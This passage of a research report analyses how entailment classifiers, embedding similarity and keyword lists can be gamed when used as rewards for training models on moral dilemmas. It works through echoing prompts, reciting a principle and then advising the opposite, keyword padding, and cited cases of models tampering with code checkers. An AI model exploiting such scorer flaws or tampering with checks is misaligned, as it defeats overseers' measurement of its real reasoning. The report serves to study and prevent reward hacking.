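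BERT came close to doing that. After training on MNLI, a standard collection with about 393,000 training pairs, it scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it was right on 95% to 99% of the entailed examples, but on the non-entailed ones it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, where guessing would score 50%. Three older models scored 11% or less in all three categories.

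BERT got every example wrong in which the subject and object swap places, as they do in "You asked your manager who took the money." It also did badly on reported speech. "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker, but BERT rejected only 22% of such hypotheses. The shop dilemma also contains reported speech: "He says he will pay it back on Friday." A classifier like BERT would probably accept an echo that dropped "he says", even though the omission would turn the brother's promise into a fact and could change what you ought to do.

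HANS scores the labels a model predicts, whereas an entailment reward uses the model's probabilities. McCoy and colleagues found that the models almost always put more than half of the probability on a single label. If the reward is the log probability of entailment, it would therefore nearly always be above −0.69 (the log of one half) when a model wrongly predicts entailment and below −0.69 when it correctly rejects entailment.

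The sentences are artificial, and some are hard to read. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed examples (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain why almost all of BERT's errors were on the non-entailed examples.

The more likely cause is the training data. MNLI has 2,158 training examples in which the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a separate rule about negation and still use the overlap heuristic everywhere else. That leaves 128 examples, about one in 3,000 of the training set, from which it can learn that matching words don't guarantee entailment. BERT was able to learn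 the difference, since it scored 100% on every HANS category after the team added similar examples to its training data.

### The same test score, a different reward

A developer usually trains or downloads one classifier and uses it for a whole training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much the result depends on luck. These runs differed only in the starting weights of the small final layer and the order of the training examples.

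| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, non-entailed subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, non-entailed constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The 100 classifiers performed nearly the same on ordinary test data, but they would differ as rewards. The worst would accept 95% of false statements made by rearranging the premise's words, and the best would accept 45%. A developer who picks a checkpoint for its MNLI accuracy therefore gets more or less random behaviour on these cases, and two teams that follow the same training procedure could see different amounts of copying in their policies. For the same reason, one training run against one checkpoint is weak evidence about that type of classifier in general.

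Testing several checkpoints on overlap cases and keeping the best offers limited protection. Even the best of the 100 checkpoints scored just above chance on lexical overlap, and none got more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequences right. This matters because a policy that shortens its prompt by cutting words will often produce subsequences.

### Words that give the label away

Some of what an entailment classifier learns has nothing to do with the premise. For SNLI, the earlier dataset on which MNLI was modeled, crowd workers read an image caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses), one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI hypotheses and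 about 53% of MNLI hypotheses, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers tended to contradict a caption by negating it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. They tended to write true sentences by making the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For sentences that might be true, they tended to add a detail, a purpose or a cause, so "because" became a sign of the neutral label. Entailed sentences were also shorter.

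*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports usable clues in six of ten datasets. The relative gains were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers had written on request. In the paper's SNLI counts, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so no single word accounts for much of the effect.

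These habits also help explain the overlap heuristic. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis with only premise words is entailed about 96% of the time (8.8 out of 8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2). Overlap is therefore a reliable sign of entailment in this data, but it becomes unreliable when a policy can choose its words to suit the classifier.

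These clues are a particular problem for moral advice, which uses "because" to give reasons and "not" and "never" to say what a person must refrain from doing. If the response is the hypothesis, each of these words could push the classifier away from "entailment" regardless of the argument. Words that lower the entailment score may have a stronger effect than words that raise it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that a hypothesis-only model in 2026 had an average confidence of 0.84 for contradictions, where negation words were the main clue, but only 0.58 for entailments.

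Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the clues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested a hypothesis-only BERT, trained on SNLI, on pairs that GPT-4 wrote. BERT labelled 88% of them correctly, compared with 72% on SNLI, which suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses contained the same clues in a more regular form.

### Larger models and longer training

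Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, offered a more hopeful result. They measured reliance on overlap with a *HEUR score*. All the test examples have high overlap. In half of them the overlap heuristic gives the right answer, and in the other half the wrong one:

$$\text{HEUR}=\text{accuracy where the heuristic is right}-\text{accuracy where it is wrong}$$

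The table shows median scores from six runs on the lexical overlap part of HANS, after one and after six passes through the training data. A classifier that always follows the heuristic scores 100, and one that ignores it scores about 0. RoBERTa is a successor to BERT with more pretraining.

| Model | Passes | MNLI accuracy | Entailed | Not entailed | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
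| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

(The paper prints 4.2 for the last score, but the two accuracies it gives differ by 7.2.)

Increasing model size and training longer both lowered the HEUR score, while MNLI accuracy hardly changed. But a low HEUR score doesn't prove that a classifier is good, because random guessing would score 0. Nearly half of BERT-base's 75-point drop came from rejecting more entailed hypotheses, and its average accuracy over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%. RoBERTa-large did improve, reaching 96%.

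The gains were much smaller when Bandel and colleagues trained models to detect paraphrases. One test pair was "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six training passes, the best model still accepted as paraphrases 58% of the pairs that shared words but differed in meaning. This matters for rewards that compare a response with a reference answer, because they depend on the same kind of judgement.

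### Newer classifiers and large language models

The models in those studies are old, but small classifiers remain attractive as rewards because a reward model has to score every sampled response. For *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI afresh. Averaged over three runs, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS as a whole and RoBERTa scored 74.5%, compared with the 50% a classifier would score by always answering "entailment".

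Ravuru and Srivastava also ran an experiment that is closer to how a reward works. A language model found ten surface patterns in MNLI that were each associated with a particular label, including three forms of word overlap. Another language model then edited pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the logical relation the same, and the researchers measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Three contradiction clues affected BERT but not RoBERTa, while both models depended on all three forms of overlap. Since a lower probability of entailment means a lower reward, a policy scored by either model could gain reward from overlap even when the logical relation stayed the same. The size of the gain is less certain, because an edit that removes one pattern usually changes other things too.

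Large language models can judge entailment without any special training. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on HANS in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, with no worked examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed cases, with the 2019 BERT result for comparison.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 16% | 4% | 16% |
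| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 also got at least 95.8% of the entailed cases right in every category. Mistral 7B got only 49% to 58% of them right, so much of its apparent strength came from a general tendency to reject. Yuan and colleagues also added an irrelevant true statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of ordinary MNLI pairs. This didn't change the correct label, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Part of the drop probably happened because the added text was odd, since repeated phrases such as "red is red" also cut accuracy, to 67.4%.

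Those models are now several generations old. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight newer ones in November 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They removed every noun from the text, which should make most pairs impossible to judge. Systems that answered without reasoning first still kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset for which annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

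The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. To check, the researchers took premises from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026 and had other language models write the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known clues. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models given that test showed the opposite pattern, so the models were evidently using clues in small words such as "not".

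However, the eight models did not need these clues, since all of them were right 93% to 98% of the time on intact pairs without them. So a current large model used as an entailment reward would probably reject most false statements made by rearranging the prompt's words. Moral arguments may be harder, because it is often unclear whether a principle follows from them, and surface clues could have more influence on the result. Nobody has measured this. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test word overlap, although they name it as a clue that some of the models may still use.

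Other recent evidence is mixed. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models judged entailment less accurately when the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that the models rely on how common the words are, and that fine-tuning on NLI data increases this reliance. Fine-tuning a large model to score entailment could therefore make it rely more on shortcuts.

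### Which text is the premise

A better classifier still leaves the wrong question, and that depends on which way the test runs. A developer can ask whether the prompt entails the response or whether the response entails a principle. Overlap in HANS means that the hypothesis's words all occur in the premise, so swapping the two texts changes which words help. Write $X$, $Y$ and $T$ for the sets of distinct words in the prompt, the response and the principle. A classifier that relied only on overlap would respond to

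$$\frac{|Y\cap X|}{|Y|}\ \text{ if the prompt is the premise,}\qquad \frac{|Y\cap T|}{|T|}\ \text{ if the response is the premise.}$$

Suppose the principle is "You should tell the truth to your manager." The table includes the two responses from the start and a third: "You should tell the truth to your manager. I would say nothing."

| Response | Prompt as premise | Response as premise |
|---|---|---|
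| Echo of the dilemma | 16/21 = 0.76 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Reasoned response | 6/28 = 0.21 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Principle, then the opposite advice | 5/12 = 0.42 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

When the prompt is the premise, every word in the response that isn't in the prompt lowers the share of overlapping words, so the best strategy is to be brief and repeat the prompt. The clues from SNLI and MNLI favor the same strategy, since short and vague hypotheses look entailed, while "because" and "never" count against a response.

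**When the response is the premise**, adding new words doesn't lower its score. The response only has to contain the principle's words somewhere, and the rest can say anything. Even a classifier that judged entailment perfectly would have a similar weakness, because a text that entails a principle normally still entails it when more text is added. A response can therefore recite the principle and then recommend the opposite. Echoing the prompt helps only to the extent that the prompt and the principle share vocabulary.

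Clues in the hypothesis matter much less in this direction. Every response to a given prompt is scored against the same principle, so a "never" in the principle shifts all the scores in a group by roughly the same amount, and GRPO largely cancels the shift. Negation in the response could still lower its score. The 133 MNLI examples with a negation only in the premise may train a classifier to output "contradiction" for that pattern. The reasoned response, which contains "would not undo that", fits the pattern when the principle is phrased positively.

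Some rewards require the response and a target text to entail each other. With a perfect classifier, only a response that means the same as the target can then get the full reward. This is reasonable when the target is a good reference answer, although it penalises sound arguments that the reference lacks. When the target is the prompt, only a restatement of the prompt can get the full reward.

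## How stock moral phrases earn reward

A response can also avoid reasoning about the shop dilemma without repeating it, as in "We should be fair and honest and treat others with respect." This is stock moral phrasing, ethical wording general enough to fit almost any dilemma. It shares no words with the prompt and doesn't indicate whether to tell the manager. Whether it earns reward depends on how the scorer measures morality. Researchers have measured morality with sentence embeddings and word lists, usually to study texts rather than to train a policy.

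### Scoring morality with embeddings

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, put verbs into questions such as "Should I murder people?" An embedding model then compared each question with two answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". With $q$, $a$ and $b$ for the embeddings of the question, the positive answer and the negative answer, the score was

$$\text{bias}(q,a,b)=\cos(a,q)-\cos(b,q),$$

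averaged over ten question templates, including "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?" A higher score means that the verb fits better with "yes".

"Smile" had the highest score, 0.348, and "murder" scored −0.515. But "rot" scored even lower, at −0.551, and the ten highest-scoring verbs included "sightsee", "picnic" and "brunch". The scores seem to measure pleasantness more than morality, partly because of how the verbs were chosen. The team took the 50 verbs most closely associated with a list of positive words and the 50 most closely associated with a list of negative ones, then confirmed the selection with a sentiment lexicon. An unpleasant duty, such as reporting a relative, was unlikely to appear among the positive verbs. Jentzsch and colleagues nevertheless suggested that scores like these could help make reinforcement learning safe for moral choices.

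Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, dropped the answers. They embedded questions about positive, neutral and negative actions, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most. They called this the *moral direction*. If $\mathbf m$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $\mathbf u$ is the embedding of any phrase, the phrase's score is

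$$\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf m=\lVert\mathbf u\rVert\cos(\mathbf u,\mathbf m).$$

Schramowski and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. The direction accounted for only 25.64% of the variation among the embeddings, but the scores agreed well with people's judgements of short phrases. They also used the direction to steer GPT-2, an early text generator, away from toxic language. They warned against using language models for moral advice.

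As a reward, the moral direction would work like an embedding reward with the same target for every prompt. A policy would need to learn only one phrase that points in that direction to earn credit on every dilemma. Repeating the prompt would help only if the prompt itself scored well.

### Whether the score follows the words

The word-averaging model from earlier shows why negation could be a problem. If a text's embedding is the average of its words' vectors, its moral score is the average of its words' scores:

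$$\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf m$$

When a phrase's score is the average of its words' scores, "not" adds its own score but can't reverse the sign of the next word's. If "help" scores 0.8, "murder" −0.8 and "not" −0.1, then "not murder" scores −0.45 and "not help" scores 0.35, so refusing to help scores higher than refusing to murder.

A contextual encoder can in principle avoid this mistake. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) tested several such encoders by computing moral directions in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. On short phrases, the correlation between the scores and human judgements ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. The team then scored film subtitles and inspected translated pairs whose scores differed sharply.

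"Traitors like you!" scored 0.19 with the English model and 0.72 with a multilingual one. The German equivalent scored −0.56 and −0.39. Hämmerl and colleagues think the English scores came from treating "like you" as affection. The multilingual model also gave 0.65 to the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison"), probably because "Gift" looks like the English word. These examples don't show how often the scorer fails, because the team looked only at the 500 pairs with the largest differences in each comparison.

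The team had more trouble with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that asks people how far they agree with moral statements. They expected the models to handle negation badly, so they removed "not" or "never" from two statements and "a lack of" from two others, and reversed the signs of those statements' scores. The results became more coherent, but other statements still got negative scores where the team expected some agreement. Several of these condemned something, and the words for what they condemned pulled the score down. The team had to reword them too.

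This would matter for moral advice, which often has to name a wrong to object to it. "Stealing from the shop was wrong" might score lower than a warm sentence about family, even though only the first makes a relevant moral judgement. Current embedding models may handle the simplest cases better, since Michail and colleagues found explicit negation the easiest change for newer models to detect. But they did not test moral scores, and adding "not" can change a sentence's embedding without moving it to the other end of a moral scale.

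The embedding models behind the moral direction are also linked to the entailment classifiers in the previous section through their training data. Simple averages of token vectors mostly failed to produce a usable direction, so Hämmerl and colleagues first trained their encoders on MNLI, where word overlap is a reliable clue to the label. They did not test whether the encoders also learned this shortcut.

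### Why a general phrase is close to many principles

A developer could replace the single moral direction with several written principles and reward a response for its similarity to them. Four short examples are "Be honest with others", "Treat others with respect", "Be fair to others" and "Do not harm others". Under the word-averaging formula, the stock phrase from the start of this section has cosines of 0.63, 0.63, 0.47 and 0.16 with them, in that order. The reasoned response about the blameless colleague scores zero with the first three and 0.09 with the last. The 0.09 comes only from the word "not", which appears in both texts.

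The reasoned response is about harm and fairness but doesn't use those words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, describe this as a gap between what a text says and what it morally implies. In their example, the rule "do not hurt others" becomes "do not push another child to the floor" in a playground and "do not emotionally abuse your partner" in a relationship. Each version fits its situation better than the general rule but repeats only part of the rule's wording.

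A better embedding model would recognise some of these connections, but a general phrase would keep a geometric advantage. Suppose there are $N$ principles, each with an embedding of length 1, and every pair has cosine $\rho$. A response that copies one principle has a cosine of 1 with it and $\rho$ with the rest, so its average cosine is

$$C=\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

A response whose embedding points in the direction of the principles' average has a cosine of $\sqrt{C}$ with every principle. Unless all the principles are identical, $C$ is less than 1, so $\sqrt{C}$ is larger than $C$. This general response therefore has a higher average similarity to the principles than an exact copy of any single one.

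The table uses ten principles and $\rho=0.3$. Its values are based on the assumption that one principle is relevant to the dilemma, and that a good argument has a cosine of 0.6 with that principle and 0.2 with each of the others. The last column is the response's cosine with the relevant principle minus its cosine with the average embedding.

| Response | Relevant principle | Average of all ten | Relevant principle minus average embedding |
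|---|---|---|---|
| General phrase at the centre | 0.61 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| Copy of the relevant principle | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Copy of another principle | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.31 |
| Argument applying the relevant principle | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

If the reward is average similarity to all ten principles, the argument scores lowest. Scoring similarity to only the relevant principle helps, but the general phrase still scores slightly higher than the argument. The general phrase also earns more than copying a guessed principle, unless the policy guesses right more than about 44% of the time. If the reward is the highest similarity to any of the ten, a policy could earn the maximum on every dilemma by reciting the same principle, which would become a different stock response.

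Subtracting the similarity to an average embedding, as in the last column, ranks the general phrase last. Pappone and colleagues made this correction in their reward for exam explanations. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies it to a model that writes consensus statements and must resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. The average there, called a "noise baseline", comes from 3,000 randomly chosen statements. The correction might also work for moral advice, but only against phrases that resemble the sample used for the average. Even with the correction, the copied principle would still score higher than the argument.

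How closely real embeddings match this geometry is uncertain. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) used five pairs of values from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal. With a standard embedding model, words from a moral dictionary grouped best into two clusters, which the researchers interpreted as roughly "do" and "don't". The best number of clusters rose to nine, close to the ten values, only after they trained the model on tweets that people had labelled by value. Without this training, an embedding may capture whether a response sounds virtuous but not distinguish honesty from loyalty, the two values that conflict in the shop dilemma.

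In the trained version, tweets labelled non-moral had an average cosine of between 0.26 and 0.33 with the tweets for every value. For tweets about care, the average ranged from 0.05 with cheating to 0.50 with purity. Each non-moral tweet may be moderately close to everything, like the general phrase in the table, or individual tweets may lie near different values and produce the same averages. Park and colleagues found non-moral tweets spread throughout the space, which fits the second explanation. They also traced some of the similarity between values to shared words, such as "God", which was common in tweets about both care and purity.

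In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (not the group that built the Tibetan translation reward) trained policies on moral dilemmas, using a small language model to grade responses against written criteria. High-reward moral responses clustered more tightly in meaning than high-reward answers to mathematics problems did. The clustering alone doesn't show whether the policies settled on stock wording or whether good answers to the same dilemma cover the same considerations.

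### Counting moral words

The oldest automatic method counts words from a list. The *Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) traces these lists to the Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2009. A later version contains 2,014 words, each assigned to a single moral category. These counts carry some information. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes earlier research comparing people's Facebook posts with their answers to a moral questionnaire. People who placed more value on care, fairness or purity used more of the matching words, but this did not hold for authority or loyalty.

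Word lists have weaknesses as rewards. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) found that matches with three moral dictionaries correlated with text length at 0.59, 0.72 and 0.98. A policy rewarded with the third dictionary could almost always raise its score just by writing more. In one 140-word post, a single use of "refuse" was enough to flag a concern with authority. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses several word lists to analyse moral explanations, and acknowledges that its method ignores context when a word has more than one meaning. One of its supplementary lists includes every word that begins with "harm", so it counts "harmless" and "harmony" along with "harmful".

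Some methods combine word lists with embeddings. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) draws an axis between the embeddings of virtue words and vice words for each moral foundation, then uses cosine similarity to measure how strongly the words in a model's justification relate to that foundation. This can pick up synonyms that aren't on the list, but it scores each word separately, so it can't detect whether the words form an argument.

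### The keyword reward in MoralReason

An and Du's MoralReason reward counts keywords from a word list. It uses no embeddings, so it isn't one of the scorers this report is mainly about. It is still useful because readers can see exactly how vocabulary earns reward, and because An and Du trained policies with it.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, separately for utilitarianism, which judges an action by its outcomes; deontology, which judges it by the duties it meets or breaks; and virtue ethics, which judges it by the character it expresses. Each dilemma had two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger language model, had reasoned through each dilemma under each framework, and the action it chose was labeled *aligned*.

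For a framework $f$ with keyword list $W_f$, the keyword part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{keyword}}=\min\Big(\sum_{w\in W_f}0.3\cdot\mathbf 1[w\text{ appears in the reasoning}],\ 2.0\Big).$$

The project page by An and Du gives "utility", "duty" and "virtue" as examples of rewarded concepts. The bracket equals 1 if the keyword appears and 0 if it doesn't, so repeating one keyword earns nothing extra. Seven different keywords reach the cap. The formula also doesn't account for how a keyword is used, so if "duty" is on the list, "I have no duty to tell her" earns the same 0.3 as "I have a duty to tell her".

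The rest of the reward is the +3, −1 or −3 for the action, which a rule-based program extracts from the response. An and Du argue that the cap prevents superficial alignment, by which they mean reasoning full of the right keywords followed by the wrong decision. The totals confirm this:

| Decision | No keywords | Seven or more keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Misaligned | −1.0 | 1.0 |
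| Unclear | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A misaligned response scores at most 1.0 and an aligned one at least 3.0, so keywords can't lift a misaligned response above an aligned one. This protection is weaker at the bottom of the table, where a response that uses seven keywords but never decides scores the same as one that makes a clear misaligned decision and uses no keywords.

However, GRPO uses only the differences within a group, and An and Du sampled four responses at a time. Suppose all four choose the aligned action and use 2, 3, 4 and 5 keywords:

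| Keywords | Action reward | Keyword reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | +1.34 |

The mean reward is 4.05, and the population standard deviation is about 0.335. The action reward cancels out, so the update depends only on vocabulary. Training would make the response with two keywords less likely even if it contained the best argument.

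When all the responses in a group agree on the action, those that use more of the listed keywords get higher advantages. The cap limits this, since four aligned responses with at least seven keywords each would all score 5.0 and have advantages of zero. Making each keyword worth 0.03 instead of 0.3 wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

Suppose instead that the response with five keywords chooses the wrong action and the other three stay the same. The totals are then 3.6, 3.9, 4.2 and 0.5, and the advantages are about +0.37, +0.57, +0.77 and −1.71. The choice of action now affects the advantages most, as An and Du intended, but among the responses that chose correctly, the one with the most keywords still gets the largest boost.

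Groups in which all four responses agree become more common as the policy learns. If each response independently has a 50% chance of being aligned, all four are aligned about 6% of the time. At 90%, this rises to about 66%. The keyword reward therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy already makes the intended choice.

### What the training runs measured

An and Du trained on 119 dilemmas and tested on 50 others. They measured the share of aligned actions that the policy chose under each framework, then converted the three results into scores that add up to 1. A score of 0.964 therefore doesn't mean the policy made the framework's choice in 96.4% of cases.

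| Target framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian policy reached its best score at the last of 150 training steps. The deontological policy peaked at step 75 and then declined. The virtue policy never improved on the original model, which already leaned towards virtue ethics. An and Du chose each policy's best checkpoint by its score on the test dilemmas, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. But the utilitarian gain is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of checkpoint, so the training clearly changed which actions that policy chose.

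**None of these results measures the reasoning.** An and Du report the actions chosen and the action part of the reward during training. They don't report a run without the keyword reward or how many keywords the policies used before and after training, and nobody rated the quality of the arguments. So it is impossible to tell whether the policies learned to reason in utilitarian terms, added utilitarian words to what they would have written anyway, or hardly changed their vocabulary. The keywords might even have helped, since a policy that writes about overall benefit before deciding may be more likely to choose the action that produces it.

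Even before any such training, language models produce a lot of high-minded moral language. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They used other language models to classify the responses by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. These classifiers placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. If a policy already writes this way, GRPO has many stock phrases to reinforce.

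Two quite different arguments can both appeal to universal principles, so similar stages don't prove that the responses were interchangeable. The judges may also have reacted to the vocabulary itself. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what ordinary alignment training already rewards, which makes their interpretation partly circular. Their comparison of reasons with decisions is harder to dismiss. Justifications and choices matched reasonably well in most models, but some consistently gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage.

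Kasat and colleagues cite An and Du's training as a first step towards closing this gap between moral language and moral reasoning. The action reward could help, since it ties the response to a decision. But the only part of the reward computed from the reasoning is higher when certain words appear, and a policy can add those words without improving its argument.

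## How training amplifies a small scoring bias

A scorer can judge nearly every text in its test set correctly and still fail as a reward. Test accuracy is an average over a fixed set of texts, but during training the policy writes the texts, and each update makes it write more of whatever scored well. Suppose a scorer overrates every response that echoes the prompt and makes no other mistakes. If 2% of the test responses are echoes, its accuracy is 98%. If the policy later echoes the prompt in 97% of its responses, the same frozen scorer misjudges 97% of them.

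### How far a KL penalty lets the policy move

The usual protection is a KL penalty. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The policy that does this best has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

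$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief about good responses and the reward as evidence that updates it. Only differences in reward affect the result. If one response scores $\Delta$ more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty.

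Suppose 2% of the starting model's responses are echoes, and each echo scores 0.15 more than any other response. That gap is modest compared with Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, where appending a query to an unrelated statement raised its cosine similarity to the query by 0.2 to 0.6. The starting odds of an echo are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Echoes at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
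| 0.10 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 29% |
| 0.02 | 1,808 | 97% |

Echoes become the majority once $\beta$ falls below $0.15/\ln 49$, or about 0.039. If they had started at 20%, any $\beta$ below 0.108 would be enough.

The example slightly overstates how common echoes become because it gives all the other responses the same score. If their scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the policy would also shift towards the best of them, and echoes would reach 20% at $\beta$ = 0.05 and 62% at $\beta$ = 0.02.

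The formula also guarantees that every response the starting model could write keeps a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but a policy that echoes the prompt 97% of the time still satisfies that guarantee. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues instead that when the penalty is weak, the objective itself specifies a distribution concentrated on a few kinds of response, which would make a policy that mostly echoes a correct solution to that objective.

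GRPO makes $\beta$ harder to interpret because it divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.05, a $\beta$ of 0.05 restrains the policy about as much as a $\beta$ of 0.0025 would with the raw rewards.

Some developers weaken the penalty further by periodically replacing the starting model in the formula with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that $i$ rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. Five rounds at 0.10 would therefore take the echoes to 97%. Real runs usually stop before the optimum, however, and their results also depend on the path training takes. In the paper's summarisation runs, such resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win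 rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, apparently because they led the policy to responses that the reward model judged more accurately.

### What a policy needs to discover the shortcut

A policy will learn to echo the prompt if it sometimes samples responses that do so, those responses score higher than the others in their group, and the KL penalty does not outweigh the gain in reward.

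GRPO can only reinforce what the policy has written. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with an answer-checker that they had altered to accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", one instruction-tuned model never wrote it during training, so the flaw did no harm.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the code that checked it. Only two of eight models learned to tamper during reinforcement learning. The team then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained tampering, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, tampered in 80% to 90% of their responses at the peak. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, so a model exposed to a shortcut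 won't necessarily adopt it.

Echoing does not need to be introduced in this way, because language models often restate a question before answering it. Roit and colleagues' summariser already took most of its words from the article before any reinforcement learning. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 responses per training step. If 2% of responses were echoes, each step would include about five, whereas a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 3,900 steps. Training can also increase echoing gradually, because a similarity reward can give a higher score to one restated sentence than to none, and a higher score to two than to one.

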